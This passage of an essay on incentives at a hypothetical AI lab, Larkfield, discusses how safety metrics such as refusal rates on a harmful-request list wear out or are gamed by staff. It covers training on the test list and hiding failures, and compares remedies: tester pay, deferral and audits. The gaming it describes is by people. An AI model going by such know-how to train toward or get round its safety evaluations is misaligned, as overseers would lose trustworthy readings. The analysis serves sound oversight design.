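Gaming is only one way a measure can lose its value. *The Performance Paradox in the Public Sector* (van Thiel and Leeuw, 2002) summarises four that the sociologist Marshall Meyer and Vipin Gupta set out in 1994.

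| How the measure wears out | What it might look like at a lab |
|---|---|
| Everyone improves, so scores bunch together | Every new model refuses more than 99% of the list |
| People learn what raises the score without improving performance | The training team trains on the list |
| Poor performers disappear | The lab drops weak models early, so all the finished ones score alike |
| The organisation ignores differences that remain | The committee treats every reading above 96% as the same |

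Only the second of these calls for a discount. Suppose one model answers seven of the 1,000 harmful requests and another answers three. The first may be more than twice as dangerous, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. The committee needs a harder list of requests to tell the models apart, because multiplying both gains by 0.6 won't help it do that.

A measure can also make performance look worse than it is. In the Netherlands, the share of crimes that police solved fell while they were arresting and prosecuting more people. Van Thiel and Leeuw report that crime had changed, partly by becoming more violent, and that the measure didn't separate serious offences from minor ones. Something similar could happen at Larkfield if attackers became more skilled and the red team added their methods to the list. The refusal rate would fall even if the model had improved, and a rule that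 counts every fall in full would penalise the lab for keeping its test up to date.

The remedy is to test the same model on both the old and new lists. If last year's model scores 98% on the old list but 93% on the new one, a new model that scores 96% on the new list has gained three points rather than lost two. Larkfield's rule would need this step whenever the list changed.

Meyer (2010) argues in *The running down of performance measures* that people's responses to a measure erode its power to separate good performance from bad. A replacement will therefore wear out too, as the job-training agencies found each time the government revised their targets. But it will work for a while, and replacing a list of metrics reduces honest effort only slightly if staff know that the new list will cover the same broad goal. Replacement also makes a discount easier to set, because the lab learns how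 fast its lists wear out.

### Paying the testers differently

Larkfield could give its testers a fixed salary instead of the shared bonus, have them report to the board, and stop the training team from choosing or grading the requests. These changes would leave the training team's incentive intact.

Equity is harder to deal with. At most AI companies, the people who assess risk get much of their pay in equity, which could lose value if they persuade the company to hold back a model. Some people who work on AI safety have therefore proposed paying risk evaluators entirely in cash. Anthropic already holds that independent outside evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company they evaluate.

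Critics object that equity makes a warning more convincing. If a tester who stands to lose $30,000 still says that the model is unsafe, colleagues have good reason to listen. Critics also argue that evaluators who are paid differently may come to seem like outsiders, and other staff may be less willing to accept a costly decision from them. The arrangement could also discourage people from taking the role, and it uses cash that a young company may prefer to spend on computing.

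The argument that equity makes warnings more convincing has some force, but most of the time evaluators raise no alarm, and the committee has to decide how much to trust a pass. The earlier example of suppressed flags showed that a pass means much less when staff have a reason to hide failures. Equity gives evaluators such a reason, so it makes their passes less credible even as it makes their alarms more credible. If colleagues respond to a warning only when it cost the tester money, the lab also has a deeper problem than its pay scheme.

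Paying testers in cash instead of shares should be affordable if only a few people do this work. If eight testers each receive $300,000 a year in shares, the switch would cost Larkfield $2.4 million a year in cash. The lab would have to define who counts as a tester, which it ought to do anyway. The executives and directors who make the final decision are a harder problem, because they usually own far more stock than any tester, and paying testers in cash doesn't change that.

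Making testers' pay independent of the result works well with a discount, because fewer people who can change the result would gain from doing so. Cash pay is easy to verify, although friendships and career hopes will still influence people. If testers are paid this way and the training team never sees the list, Larkfield could reasonably drop the 0.6 weight.

### Pay that waits for the consequences

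Banks have tried to make people care about later harm by deferring bonuses, which means holding the money for some years and being able to cancel it. They have sometimes also used clawbacks, which recover bonuses already paid.

Deferring bonuses could discourage gaming at Larkfield. Suppose a team member would honestly earn a $2,000 bonus but can raise it to $6,000 by gaming the list. The lab holds each bonus for three years and cancels the bonus if it discovers that the reading was false. The team member can still expect to earn more by gaming unless the chance of discovery is above two-thirds. If discovery would also cancel $12,000 of bonuses from earlier years, that threshold falls to about 22%.

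Cancelling bonuses only after a serious incident would leave most gaming undetected, because serious incidents are rare. It would also give staff a reason to hide an incident that could cost them three years of bonuses. It would be better to cancel a bonus when a later audit contradicts the metric, and to let anyone who reports the problem first keep theirs.

The experience of banks is mixed. After its phony-accounts scandal, Wells Fargo's board cancelled or recovered more than $130 million in pay awarded to the former chief executive and former head of the retail bank. A company can therefore take back large sums, but Wells Fargo did so only after years of misconduct and a public outcry. In *The Wages of Failure*, Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010) calculated that the top executives of Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers took out about $2.4 billion in bonuses and share sales between 2000 and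 2008, the year both firms collapsed. Deferring pay for longer would have left much more of that money at risk.

However, it might not have changed their decisions, because having pay at stake doesn't make people avoid a danger they don't see. *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2011) found no evidence that banks did better in the crisis if their chief executives' interests were more closely aligned with those of shareholders. Many of these executives lost fortunes on shares they had kept.

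Theory also favours moderate deferral. In *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) conclude that moderate mandatory deferral reliably leads managers to take more care over risk only if those managers have good enough job offers elsewhere, and that very strict requirements backfire. Skilled AI staff usually have good offers. Their shares also often vest over several years, so a lab could add a safety condition without making anyone wait longer.

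Cancelling money that the lab still holds is much easier than recovering money that somebody has spent, so Larkfield should prefer deferral to clawbacks. At best, either one reduces gaming, and the committee would still need an audit or a discount to decide in December whether to believe a reading of 98%.

### The seven safeguards compared

These ratings are judgements about a lab like Larkfield, where staff own shares and the metric is a refusal rate.

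| Safeguard | Information kept | Effort kept | Ease of enforcement | Relation to a discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave safety metrics out of pay | Good, but shares still create pressure | Weak unless rewards for speed fall too | Easy for bonuses, hard for promotions | Removes the need for the stricter weight |
| Audit measures and outside testing | Best, if the questions stay secret | Good, with some gaming of the old metric | Moderate, and depends on access and who pays | Makes it unnecessary for any model audited in time |
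| Hide or randomise what counts | Good for test questions, poor for pay weights | Fair, since staff want pay for extra risk | Easy with a public draw | Combines well and allows a smaller discount |
| Subjective evaluation | Fair, because favouritism replaces gaming | Good on work that metrics miss | Hard | Opinions may need a discount of their own |
| Replace worn-out metrics | Good until staff learn the new one | Good | Easy, if the lab runs both lists together | Combines well |
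| Separate testers from rewards, and pay them in cash | Good | Good for the training team, less certain for testers | Easy for pay, hard for friendships | May remove the need for the stricter weight |
| Defer pay or claw it back | Modest, and depends on later discovery | Fair to good | Easy to cancel pay, hard to recover it | Combines well but can't replace it |
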